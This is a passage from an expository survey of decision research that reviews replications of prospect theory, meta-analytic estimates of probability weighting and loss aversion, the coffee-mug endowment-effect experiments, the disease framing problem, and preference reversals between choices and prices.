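Higher stakes did not remove the largest distortion, the overvaluing of small chances of winning. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran experiments in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. On average, the students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little risk aversion when the chance of winning was high. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low risk aversion to the method, because Kachelmeier and Shehata had asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than the values that people's choices imply.

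### Replication

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri et al. (2020) report the most extensive test of the original problems. They gave 17 of the 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit the place and time. With the data pooled across countries, 94% of the items replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts between pairs of items. The contrasts matter more because it takes a pair of choices to violate expected utility theory.

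When Ruggeri et al. analysed each country separately, 77% of the effects for single items were smaller than those found in 1979. The reflection effect was the least reliable, replicating in 73% of the tests across countries and items, whereas the other effects appeared consistently in all 19 countries.

Originally, 65% of participants chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, but participants in the replication split almost evenly. The contrast between this problem and the one with a sure 3,000 still replicated. The only contrast that failed to replicate was between this problem and its mirror image in losses. Participants were also evenly divided on the loss version, so there was no preference to reverse when gains became losses.

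Prospect theory could account for 91% of participants' pairs of choices, but people answering at random would score 75%. Two choices between two options can combine in four ways, and the theory allows three of them, because any pair that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. It is more informative to compare the 47% of pairs that fitted prospect theory alone with the 9% that fitted neither theory. The remaining 44% were consistent with expected utility theory. Participants also varied. The most common number of pairs on which a participant departed from expected utility theory in the predicted direction was five. An observer who assumed that everyone always chose as the majority did would often be wrong about a particular person.

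### The problem of noise

Random error can produce the same pattern as the common-ratio effect. Suppose everyone follows expected utility theory and slightly prefers the sure 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000, but sometimes chooses the wrong option by accident. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the errors stay the same size, people will make more mistakes in the second problem. With normally distributed errors, for example, the share choosing the 3,000 would fall from 80% to about 58%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

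McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people to value gambles rather than choose between them. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) replied to this conclusion in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They proved that under common models of random choice, average valuations can differ in almost any way even if people follow expected utility theory. They recommended a stricter test using choices, which counts a violation only if the more frequent choice changes from one problem to the other. In the example with normal errors, noise moves the share from 80% towards 50% but never past it. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, the share fell to 35%. The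 even split that Ruggeri et al. found is harder to distinguish from noise.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their test to 143 earlier experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues had collected. They found a common-ratio effect in 41% and the reverse effect in 7%. Blavatskyy and colleagues had used a less demanding test and found the effect in 59.4%, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse in 10.5%. Errors can take more complicated forms than the simple kind above, and a theory that allows errors of any kind can fit nearly any result. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allowed for every form of error would hardly ever detect a real violation.

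The effect depends heavily on the numbers in the problem. According to Blavatskyy and colleagues, it is more likely when the experimenter cuts the probabilities heavily, the two prizes are close in size, the question uses simple probabilities, and the prizes are large and imaginary. Kahneman and Tversky's problem has all of these features.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people. They found both the common-ratio and the common-consequence effects near the probabilities used in the classic experiments. Across much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed.

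McGranaghan and colleagues also found that people tend to like mixtures of options. For example, a sure $27 and a 90% chance of $35 can be combined into a mixture that gives a 90% chance of receiving the $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble. Under expected utility theory, the mixture must rank between its two parts, but participants on average liked such mixtures more than their preferences for the parts could explain. None of the leading models they considered, including prospect theory, predicts this combination of results under its usual assumptions. However, the most common combination accounted for only 15% of individual observations.

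Together, these experiments support Kahneman and Tversky's claim that people violate expected utility theory, and the classic pattern does appear in problems like theirs. They give much less support to the idea that one weighting function describes how people treat probabilities in general.

### Fit and parameters

Researchers have now estimated the theory's parameters hundreds of times. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average value function had an exponent of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so it was more curved than Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88. To compare weighting functions, Imai and colleagues used this formula as their baseline:

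w(p) = δ × p^γ / (δ × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ measures how sensitive people are to differences in probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The average γ was 0.68, where 1 would be full sensitivity, and the average δ was 0.98. Imai and colleagues estimated a 99.2% chance that a new study would find a γ below 1, so reduced sensitivity to probability is the theory's most secure quantitative result.

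The exact parameter values are much less certain. If the average values are used in the formulas, a 10% chance of $25 is worth about $1.94. This is below its expected value of $2.50, so the model no longer predicts an appetite for long shots. The parameters are correlated and come from studies with different methods, so a set of averages may not describe any actual person, and modellers cannot safely assume that it will produce realistic behaviour.

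The best predictor of a study's estimates was the method used to obtain them. For example, people who worked through a list of sure amounts seemed to have a less curved value function than people who made separate choices between two gambles. Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies might explain part of this. Even after allowing for method and many other characteristics, they could explain only about a fifth of the variation in γ between studies.

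Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, examined whether the theory has the right form by testing how well a few simple rules could account for each person's choices. One such rule is to pick the gamble with the better most likely payoff. In a dataset of 686 people who each made at least 400 choices, 61.5% followed a small set of rules more closely than cumulative prospect theory could explain. The figure was 23% under a more cautious method that allowed for the particular selection of problems. The extra regularity was small on average, and in another dataset of 139 people only 14% departed from the theory in this way. When Seror let each person in that second dataset have their own reference point, the figure fell to 1.4%. This gives some support to the idea of reference points, but it means a modeller also has to find out what each person's reference point is.

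Some of prospect theory's apparent success may come from its flexibility. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated choices from an expected utility model and tested whether standard statistical methods could distinguish it from a model with probability weighting. The two models had the same number of parameters, but the second could fit a wider range of behaviour. Two common criteria that penalise models for their number of parameters picked the correct model only 48% of the time. A measure that accounted for the range of data each model could fit was right 99% of the time. When Cueva applied this measure to real choices, it favoured simpler models with probability weighting over fuller versions of prospect theory.

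### Utilities inferred from gambles

Suppose an observer uses Ramsey's lottery method to measure the utilities of someone who follows the 1992 formulas perfectly. The observer sets the utility of getting nothing at 0 and the utility of getting $25 at 1.

The person values a 10% chance of $25 at $3.70, so the observer gives $3.70 a utility of 0.10. They value a 50% chance of $25 at $9.34, so the observer gives $9.34 a utility of 0.50. The observer then asks about a 50% chance of $9.34. The person values it at $3.49, so the observer has to give $3.49 a utility of 0.25, which is two and a half times the utility of $3.70.

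The person makes no random errors and always prefers more money to less. The contradiction arises only because the observer assumes that people weight outcomes by their probabilities. An observer who knew the person's weighting function could use its weights in place of the probabilities and recover the value function exactly.

In this idealised case the irrationality only makes the preferences harder to learn. With a real person, the observer has to estimate the weighting function from noisy choices, and the estimate may depend on how they ask. They also have to decide whether the weights are part of the person's preferences. The economist Ryan Oprea has found similar valuations even when the risk is removed, which suggests that the weights partly reflect difficulty in evaluating complicated options. But a person might understand the odds perfectly, think the matter over and still want to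 pay extra for certainty. Correcting for the weights would then remove a preference that the person endorses.

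## Loss aversion and the endowment effect

The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out of choices among losses alone, so measuring it requires bets that could end in either a gain or a loss.

### A kink at the reference point

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and λ is the ratio of the loss's weight to the gain's. At a λ of 2, losing $10 is twice as bad as winning $10 is good. At a λ of 1, the loss and the gain have equal weight, and a λ below 1 is called loss tolerance.

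Unlike loss aversion, ordinary risk aversion in expected utility theory comes from the curve of the utility function, since each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a person owns $50,000 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption. They would risk $10 on a coin toss if a win paid $10.01, because the curve is almost a straight line over so small a range. Loss aversion is a kink in the value function at the reference point, where the slope changes abruptly, so it matters however small the stakes are. With a λ of 2 and no curvature, the same person would want a win to pay more than $20.

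A more sharply curved utility function could also explain why someone refuses a small bet, but it would have absurd consequences for large ones. Suppose a person would turn down a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10 at any level of wealth. Under expected utility theory, the next $11 must then be worth less to them than the last $10, so an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value each time they become $21 richer. By the time they were about $1,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth roughly 1% of what it was worth before. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) point out in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that Bengt Hansson and Matthew Rabin proved results of this kind. Refusals of small bets therefore need some other explanation, and loss aversion is the usual one.

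If a person is only just willing to accept a coin toss that wins G or loses L, the value function gives:

λ = (G / L)^α

With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for α, a person would need to stand to win about $25 to accept a coin flip that could lose them $10. This assumes that people give a 50% chance the same weight for gains and losses.

### Coffee mugs

The best-known evidence for loss aversion outside gambling comes from coffee mugs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. (The Coase theorem implies that if trading costs nothing, it makes little difference to who ends up with a good who owned it first.)

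In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash a token would bring them and gave about half the students a token to sell. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly the number theory predicted.

The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore. They took no account of who liked mugs, so about half of the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds, the students made only a fifth of the expected trades. The median seller asked for more than twice what the median buyer offered, and practice did not narrow the gap. The students had reason to answer carefully, because the experimenters picked one round at random and carried out its trades.

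Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran another experiment, with 59 students, to test whether the sellers were asking for more than they would accept, as people do when they haggle. They drew the price at random and explained that nobody's answer could affect it. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25.

Another experiment, with 77 students, added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and said, for each possible price, whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money. Sellers faced the same options, since they too would go home with either a mug or the money. Yet the median value of a mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

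Loss aversion explains the difference between sellers' and choosers' prices by their reference points. A chooser counts the mug as a gain. A seller already has it, so giving it up is a loss, and its value is multiplied by λ. Sellers' prices were about 2.3 times choosers' prices, close to the λ of 2.25 from gambles. If buyers had also treated the money they spent as a loss, they would have offered only about $1.40, but they offered more. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people are much more reluctant to sell than to buy. The finding about buyers is less secure, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, so those buyers were reluctant to spend.

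The tokens produced no such gap because they were worth only the cash they could be exchanged for. Someone who swaps a five-dollar note for six dollars doesn't feel the loss of the note.

Knetsch had found a similar effect without any money. He gave one class mugs and later offered them a bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange, and 89% kept the mug. He gave another class the chocolate first, and only 10% swapped it for a mug. A third class started with neither item and chose between the two, and 56% took the mug. If the classes had similar tastes, at least 79% of the students would have kept whichever item they received first. An observer who sees a student keep a mug therefore learns little about whether that student prefers mugs to chocolate.

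### Other explanations of the endowment effect

Neither confusion about the rules nor sentimental attachment explains the mug experiments well. Confusion should also have affected trading in the tokens, which followed the same procedure. Sentimental attachment usually takes time to develop, and the students had owned their mugs for only a few minutes.

Inertia is a more serious rival explanation. People may leave things as they are unless they have a good reason to change them, whether or not the change involves a loss. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews the argument and concludes that inertia could account for much of the evidence, including the endowment effect. It would explain why Knetsch's students kept what they had. It would also make buyers offer less than choosers, but they clearly did so in only one of the two experiments. Another possibility is that owning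 a thing makes people like it more. The comparison between sellers and choosers cannot rule this out, because only the sellers owned a mug.

The loss-aversion account predicts that people who are more averse to losses in bets will also have a larger gap between their selling and buying prices for a mug, because λ is supposed to determine both. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the two in 2020. Zeif and Yechiam argue that the similar format of the questions could have created it, and they found only a weak correlation when they used a different format. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues report that most people in their surveys of the US population showed an endowment effect, but that it was unrelated to any of their measures of loss aversion. The endowment effect therefore looks real, but it is weak evidence about λ,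 and an observer shouldn't use a person's mug price to predict how they will bet.

### Estimates of λ

Economists have used the loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 for decades, often in models of financial markets. Tversky and Kahneman based it on 25 students, whose answers did not affect their pay. The two researchers did not report how much the estimate varied between students.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), shows that the reported estimates are skewed, with a median of 1.69, and that about 94% of them are above 1.

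Part of the skew arises because λ is a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who counts losses double and another who counts gains double. Their λs are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though the two people are exact opposites. Skew can raise the mean well above the median. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median λ of the same group, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

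The value of λ can even depend on the currency unit if researchers let the exponent α differ between gains and losses, because λ then compares a loss of one unit of money with a gain of one unit. For example, with exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes about 1.26 in cents, although the person's choices are the same.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a mean λ of only 1.31. They gathered published experiments with bets that mixed gains and losses, kept the 19 datasets (from 17 articles) whose raw data they could obtain, and fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. Only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

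Brown and colleagues covered far more evidence, while Walasek and colleagues avoided the differences that arise when each study fits its own model. Neither approach can correct for the questions that the original experimenters asked. If those questions made people look more averse to losses than they were, combining more studies would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### The effect of the other bets

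Many experiments show people a list of bets with the same possible win and increasing losses. In one list that Zeif and Yechiam criticise, each bet is a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $10, $25, $50 or $100. The researcher calculates λ by dividing the win by the smallest loss the person refuses. Someone who accepts a loss of $25 but refuses one of $50 gets a λ of 2, and someone who refuses every bet gets a λ of 10. No loss is larger than the win, so the list has no bet that only a loss-tolerant person would accept. Careless answers therefore push the average up. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that people who answered at random would have a mean λ of 3.47.

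They also tested the problem directly, using imaginary money. In their first study, 400 people considered a list of coin tosses that could win $6 or lose an amount that was usually smaller. Only 22.8% accepted the bet that would win or lose $6. In the second study, with 401 other people, the losses ranged evenly from $4 to $8. This time 50.7% accepted the same bet, and the median λ was 1. The order of the bets also mattered in the first study, where the mean λ was 1.59 when the losses steadily increased and 1.32 when the bets came in random order.

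Zeif and Yechiam found loss aversion at higher stakes even with balanced lists. The mean λ was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for amounts around $100. These results suggest that λ rises with the amount at stake, whereas the usual formula uses a single λ for all amounts.

The list may have this effect because people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have recently seen. A win of £10 seems fairly large among wins of up to £20 but small among wins of up to £40. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart varied these ranges in 2015 and reported that loss aversion could disappear or even reverse. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different bets in each condition. When they used only the bets that all conditions shared, λ no longer differed between conditions.

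In a reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart accepted this point about λ. But they showed that people's willingness to accept the shared bets still differed greatly between conditions, so the other bets on the list did affect their choices. They also split a large set of choices at random and estimated each person's λ from each half. A person's rank in one half did not predict their rank in the other, partly because λ, the weight a person gives to losses, is hard to separate from a general tendency to refuse bets.

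### Loss tolerance

The people in these experiments may be as unrepresentative as the bets. In early 2020, Chapman and colleagues offered a representative sample of 1,000 US adults a coin toss that would win $10 or lose $12, with real money at stake. The bet loses $1 on average, but 60% took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. A panel of 87 experts had predicted that 31% of the students and 30% of the general public would accept.

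When the choice was between $5.90 for certain and a coin toss for $15 or nothing, 39% of the public took the gamble, compared with 49% of students. The public was therefore more cautious than the students about gains, though less cautious about losses, which is hard to describe with a single measure of risk aversion.

To estimate λ for each person, Chapman and colleagues used an adaptive method, in which a computer chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It starts by treating all values from 0.1 to 4.5 for λ, and from 0.2 to 1.7 for the exponent α, as equally likely. It then asks the question whose answer should best distinguish between the possibilities, and uses Bayes' rule to make values that fit the answer more probable and the others less so, while allowing for mistakes. If someone accepts the bet to win $10 or lose $12, for example, a λ below 1 becomes more likely, and the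 computer may next offer a bet with a larger loss. Some of the 20 questions involve only gains or only losses, which helps to separate curvature from λ.

By this measure, 57% of the sample were loss tolerant, compared with 32% of the students. In two other measurements of the US public, which used a shorter version of the method, the share was 47% to 55%. The method started from an average λ of 2.3, so its starting assumptions are unlikely to have produced this result. The choices themselves also show loss tolerance, since almost 40% of the sample accepted at least one coin toss in which they could lose more than twice what they could win.

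Cognitive ability helps explain why students differ from the general population. People who scored higher on nine reasoning questions tended to have a higher λ, though the correlation was a modest 0.20. The highest-scoring third accepted 35% of the mixed bets that would lose money on average, compared with 60% for the lowest-scoring third. University students tend to score well on such tests, so experiments on students will find more loss aversion than there is in the population.

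Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with somewhat higher estimates of λ in studies of the general population than in studies of students. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the choice of bets may explain the high estimates. One well-known population study found a median λ of 2.38, but none of the 56 gambles it offered had a negative expected value, so it could hardly detect people who would accept such bets.

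The main limitation of the new figures is that the stakes were small. If λ rises with the amount at risk, as Zeif and Yechiam found, fewer people would be loss tolerant when deciding about a house or a pension. Chapman and colleagues also gave people money at the start to cover their losses, so some may have felt that they were not really losing anything. However, a model in which people counted this money as part of their winnings predicted 59% of their choices correctly, compared with 74% for a model in which they did not. Inattention does not seem to explain the result either, since 53% of those who passed every attention check were loss tolerant.

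Loss-tolerant people also reported more recent gambling, more financial shocks and fewer savings, and they kept a larger share of those savings in stocks, which suggests that the measure captures something real. Chapman and colleagues could not tell whether loss tolerance causes these outcomes or results from them. In an earlier survey of 2,000 people, the correlation between a person's λ measured twice, about six months apart, was 0.38, and 71% of those who were loss tolerant the first time were loss tolerant again. λ was therefore more stable than Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's result would suggest, but there is still a lot of uncertainty about any one person's λ.

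### One λ for everyone

Suppose an observer wants to estimate how much a person would value winning a concert ticket, and the person is just willing to accept a coin toss in which they either win the ticket or lose $30. Ignoring curvature, the ticket is worth λ × $30 to them, measured in money they might win. An observer who assumes that everyone has a λ of 1.955 will estimate its value at about $59. If the person's λ is 3, the ticket is worth $90, so this estimate is too low but closer than the $30 the observer would get by ignoring loss aversion. But if their λ is 0.8, the ticket is worth $24, and correcting for loss aversion has raised the estimate from $30 to $59 when it should have lowered it.

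In this example, assuming a λ of 1.955 gives a better estimate than assuming a λ of 1 only if the person's true λ is above about 1.48. In Chapman and colleagues' main sample, two-thirds of people had an estimated λ below 1.23. If those estimates are right, correcting everyone by the average from the literature would make the observer's conclusions worse for two-thirds of people or more, at least for small stakes.

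The observer could do better by estimating λ separately for each person from bets with known amounts of money, including some where the loss is larger than the win. Such estimates are noisy, so using a range of likely values of λ for each person would be safer than using a single number.

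## Framing effects and preference reversals

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and the wording of a question can move that point. Tversky and Kahneman used this to reverse a majority's choice without changing the options. When a change in wording alone changes what people choose, psychologists call it a framing effect.

### The disease problem

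In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between a programme under which "200 people will be saved" and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most (72%) chose the certain option.

Another 155 students read the same story with the programmes described by how many people would die. Under one programme, "400 people will die". Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option this time.

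If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two pairs of programmes have the same outcomes. But the first wording makes 600 deaths the reference point, so each survivor counts as a gain. In the second, the reference point is that nobody dies, so each death counts as a loss. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses.

The 1992 formulas reproduce the reversal, although Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from choices about money. If lives saved count as gains, saving 600 people is worth 3^0.88 ≈ 2.63 times as much as saving 200. A one-third chance has a weight of 0.336, so the gamble is worth 0.336 × 2.63 ≈ 0.88 times as much as the certain option. If deaths count as losses, 600 deaths are 1.5^0.88 ≈ 1.43 times as bad as 400. A two-thirds chance has a weight of 0.564, so the gamble is 0.564 × 1.43 ≈ 0.81 times as bad as the certain deaths.

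The effect has replicated well, but it is usually smaller than in the 1981 study. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the problem in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. In Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risk, the average effect was small to moderate.

### "At least 200"

Some critics doubt that the two wordings describe the same programmes. In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the certain option saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so choosing it only in the first version is consistent.

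David Mandel reported in 2014 that most respondents read "200" as a minimum, and that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". However, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had added "exactly" to the problem in 2013 and still found a clear effect. In 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin also found framing effects after removing the ambiguity.

Tversky and Kahneman's own wording changed slightly as well. In an earlier report, *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980), they told students to assume the programmes would have the stated consequences, and support for the certain option fell from 76% to 13%. In the 1981 version, they called the numbers "exact scientific estimates", and support fell from 72% to 22%. The effect was smaller with the more precise instruction, but the students were different, and an exact estimate is not quite the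 same as an exact number of survivors.

A related objection is that the description of the certain option doesn't state its full outcome, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou varied which outcomes the descriptions mentioned and reported in 2024 that the missing outcomes explained part of the framing effect, but a considerable effect remained. Both objections probably account for some of the 50-point shift in the 1981 data. Neither applies to Tversky and Kahneman's problems about money, which are fully described.

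### Adding up two choices

In one of these problems, 150 students had to make two decisions, and the instructions told them to look at both before answering:

- Decision 1: a sure gain of $240 (chosen by 84%), or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Decision 2: a sure loss of $750 (chosen by 13%), or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

The most common combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. To compare the combinations, add the sure amount to each outcome of the gamble:

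Sure gain and risky loss: a 25% chance of winning $240, and a 75% chance of losing 1,000 − 240 = $760

Risky gain and sure loss: a 25% chance of winning 1,000 − 750 = $250, and a 75% chance of losing $750

The unpopular combination is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman gave a different group of 86 students the two combinations with the amounts already added up, all of them chose the better one. Real money made little difference. When the stakes were 50 times smaller and one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still chose the worse combination and 6% chose the better one.

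The students evidently treated the two decisions as separate problems. People often separate decisions about money in this way, which economists call mental accounting. Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 note. Of these, 88% said they would still buy the ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another. In both cases the person is $10 poorer and can see the play for $10. But a replacement ticket seems to raise the cost of the play to $20, while people don't connect the lost note with the play.

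The two-gamble problem is the easiest kind of framing effect for an observer to deal with. Everyone wants the extra $10, but splitting the decision in two hides it from them. The lost-ticket problem is less clear, because some people may really mind paying twice for the same play.

### From groups to individuals

Each student saw only one version of the disease problem, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, the percentages limit how many people would have switched from the certain option to the gamble had they seen both versions. Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points, so at least 50% would have switched. At most 72% could have, because only 72% chose the certain option to begin with. These limits assume that seeing one version would not affect a person's answer to the other.

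Tversky and Kahneman tested individuals on a version of the two-stage game from 1979, with prizes of $30 and $45, and on the equivalent choice without stages. Of the 205 people who answered both, 101 gave matching answers, 83 preferred the $30 only in the two-stage version, and 21 preferred it only in the version without stages.

About half of these people contradicted themselves, but some of them were probably careless. If mistakes are equally likely in both questions, they should produce as many switches in one direction as in the other. The surplus of switches in one direction, 62 people or 30%, is therefore a better estimate of how many people the framing affected. An observer who assumed that everyone responded to the frame would be wrong about most of them.

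Consistent answers don't prove that a person has a settled ranking, either. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that people who like to think things through were more consistent than others when they saw both versions of a problem. But the framing affected their first answers about as much as it affected other people's. They may have remembered those answers and stuck to them.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

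People can also rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. Procedure invariance is the requirement that the ranking stay the same. For example, a person who would choose one bet over another should also put a higher price on the bet they would choose.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of bets to elicit violations of this requirement. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets have almost equal expected values, $3.95 and $3.94.

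In their first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed this to people anchoring on the amount they could win when they set a price for a bet. That amount needs little adjustment for a 99% chance of $4, but a lot for a 33% chance of $16. People choosing between two bets don't have this starting point.

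They also checked whether careless answers could explain the pattern. Suppose people have one true ranking of each pair but sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing. Let p be the share of cases in which they truly prefer the safer bet. To fit the results, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is 0.5. If p were 0.5, the two kinds of reversal would also be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all cases.

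In another experiment, 14 students played for real money. They considered every choice and price three times, and the experimenter urged them to reconsider before giving their final answers. Even so, 11 of them made the predicted reversal at least once. One student, whose interview was transcribed, chose the safer bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. If the student paid 550 points for the long shot, swapped it for the safer bet and sold that for 400, they would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

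Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students and tried to talk them out of their answers. Six changed their minds with a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how they could lose money in this way. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

### Trying to make reversals disappear

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and found the same effect, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Economists still had doubts. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible flaws in the original studies, including that psychologists had run them, which might have made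 the participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott strengthened the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and controlled for bargaining habits.

Preference reversals were less persistent in market experiments. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether report that reversals appeared in the first round of an auction. According to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), researchers eventually eliminated reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered their real preferences, or they may have only learned to keep their answers consistent. Few important decisions offer the same practice, since most people choose a career or a surgical treatment only a handful of times.

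In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated what causes the inconsistency. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then asks them to choose between each bet and $5. If they prefer the long shot to the $5, and the $5 to the safer bet, their choices form a cycle. If they take the $5 over both bets, their choices are consistent and, judged by those choices, the $6 price was too high.

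Only 10% of the reversals involved cycles, so giving up transitivity would explain very few of them. In the other 90%, prices and choices disagreed, and by far the most common reason was that people had priced the long shot too high.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested the same idea by repeating questions many times. They had 184 participants choose eight times between a long shot and a safer bet. Participants also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of sure amounts, and Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to infer how much each participant valued each bet. Participants then valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider to the amount they considered equally good.

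| | Long shot: 25% chance of £50 | Safer bet: 80% chance of £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £12.50 | £9.60 |
| Average value inferred from choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Average value stated directly | £18.32 | £8.87 |

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices, only 13 people had a ranking that conflicted with their direct choices between the bets. When they used the values people stated directly, 117 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, but chose the safer bet all eight times.

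The stated values contained more than noise, since people who valued this long shot highly also tended to value a similar one highly, with a rank correlation of 0.915. But the difference between the slider values someone gave the long shot and the safer bet had no correlation with the difference inferred from their choices. Each method gave a fairly stable ranking, but the two rankings disagreed. Loomes and Pogrebna used choices as their baseline for convenience and declined to say which method reveals people's true preferences.

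### Constructed preferences

Slovic concluded that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, partly in response to how the question is asked. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Slovic quotes a comparison by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler involving three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third thinks they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the third umpire came closest to describing how preferences work.

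Preference reversals also occur without gambles. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath gave other groups the same problem with one number missing, and asked them to fill in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the more expensive programme. Slovic explains that when people choose, they look for a reason they can defend, and saving more lives is a good one. Filling in a number makes them put a monetary value on each extra life.

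The form of the answer matters too. Asking people for a price in dollars seems to draw their attention to prizes in dollars. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free films, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Slovic limited the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. Even for these choices, the reversals don't prove that people had no preference beforehand. Someone might have a clear ranking of two bets but be bad at pricing them. This seems a natural explanation for people who always choose the safer bet but price the long shot above its maximum payout. It works less well for the road safety problem, since neither choosing nor filling in the missing number is obviously the more reliable way to find out how someone values lives.

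### Prices from arbitrary numbers

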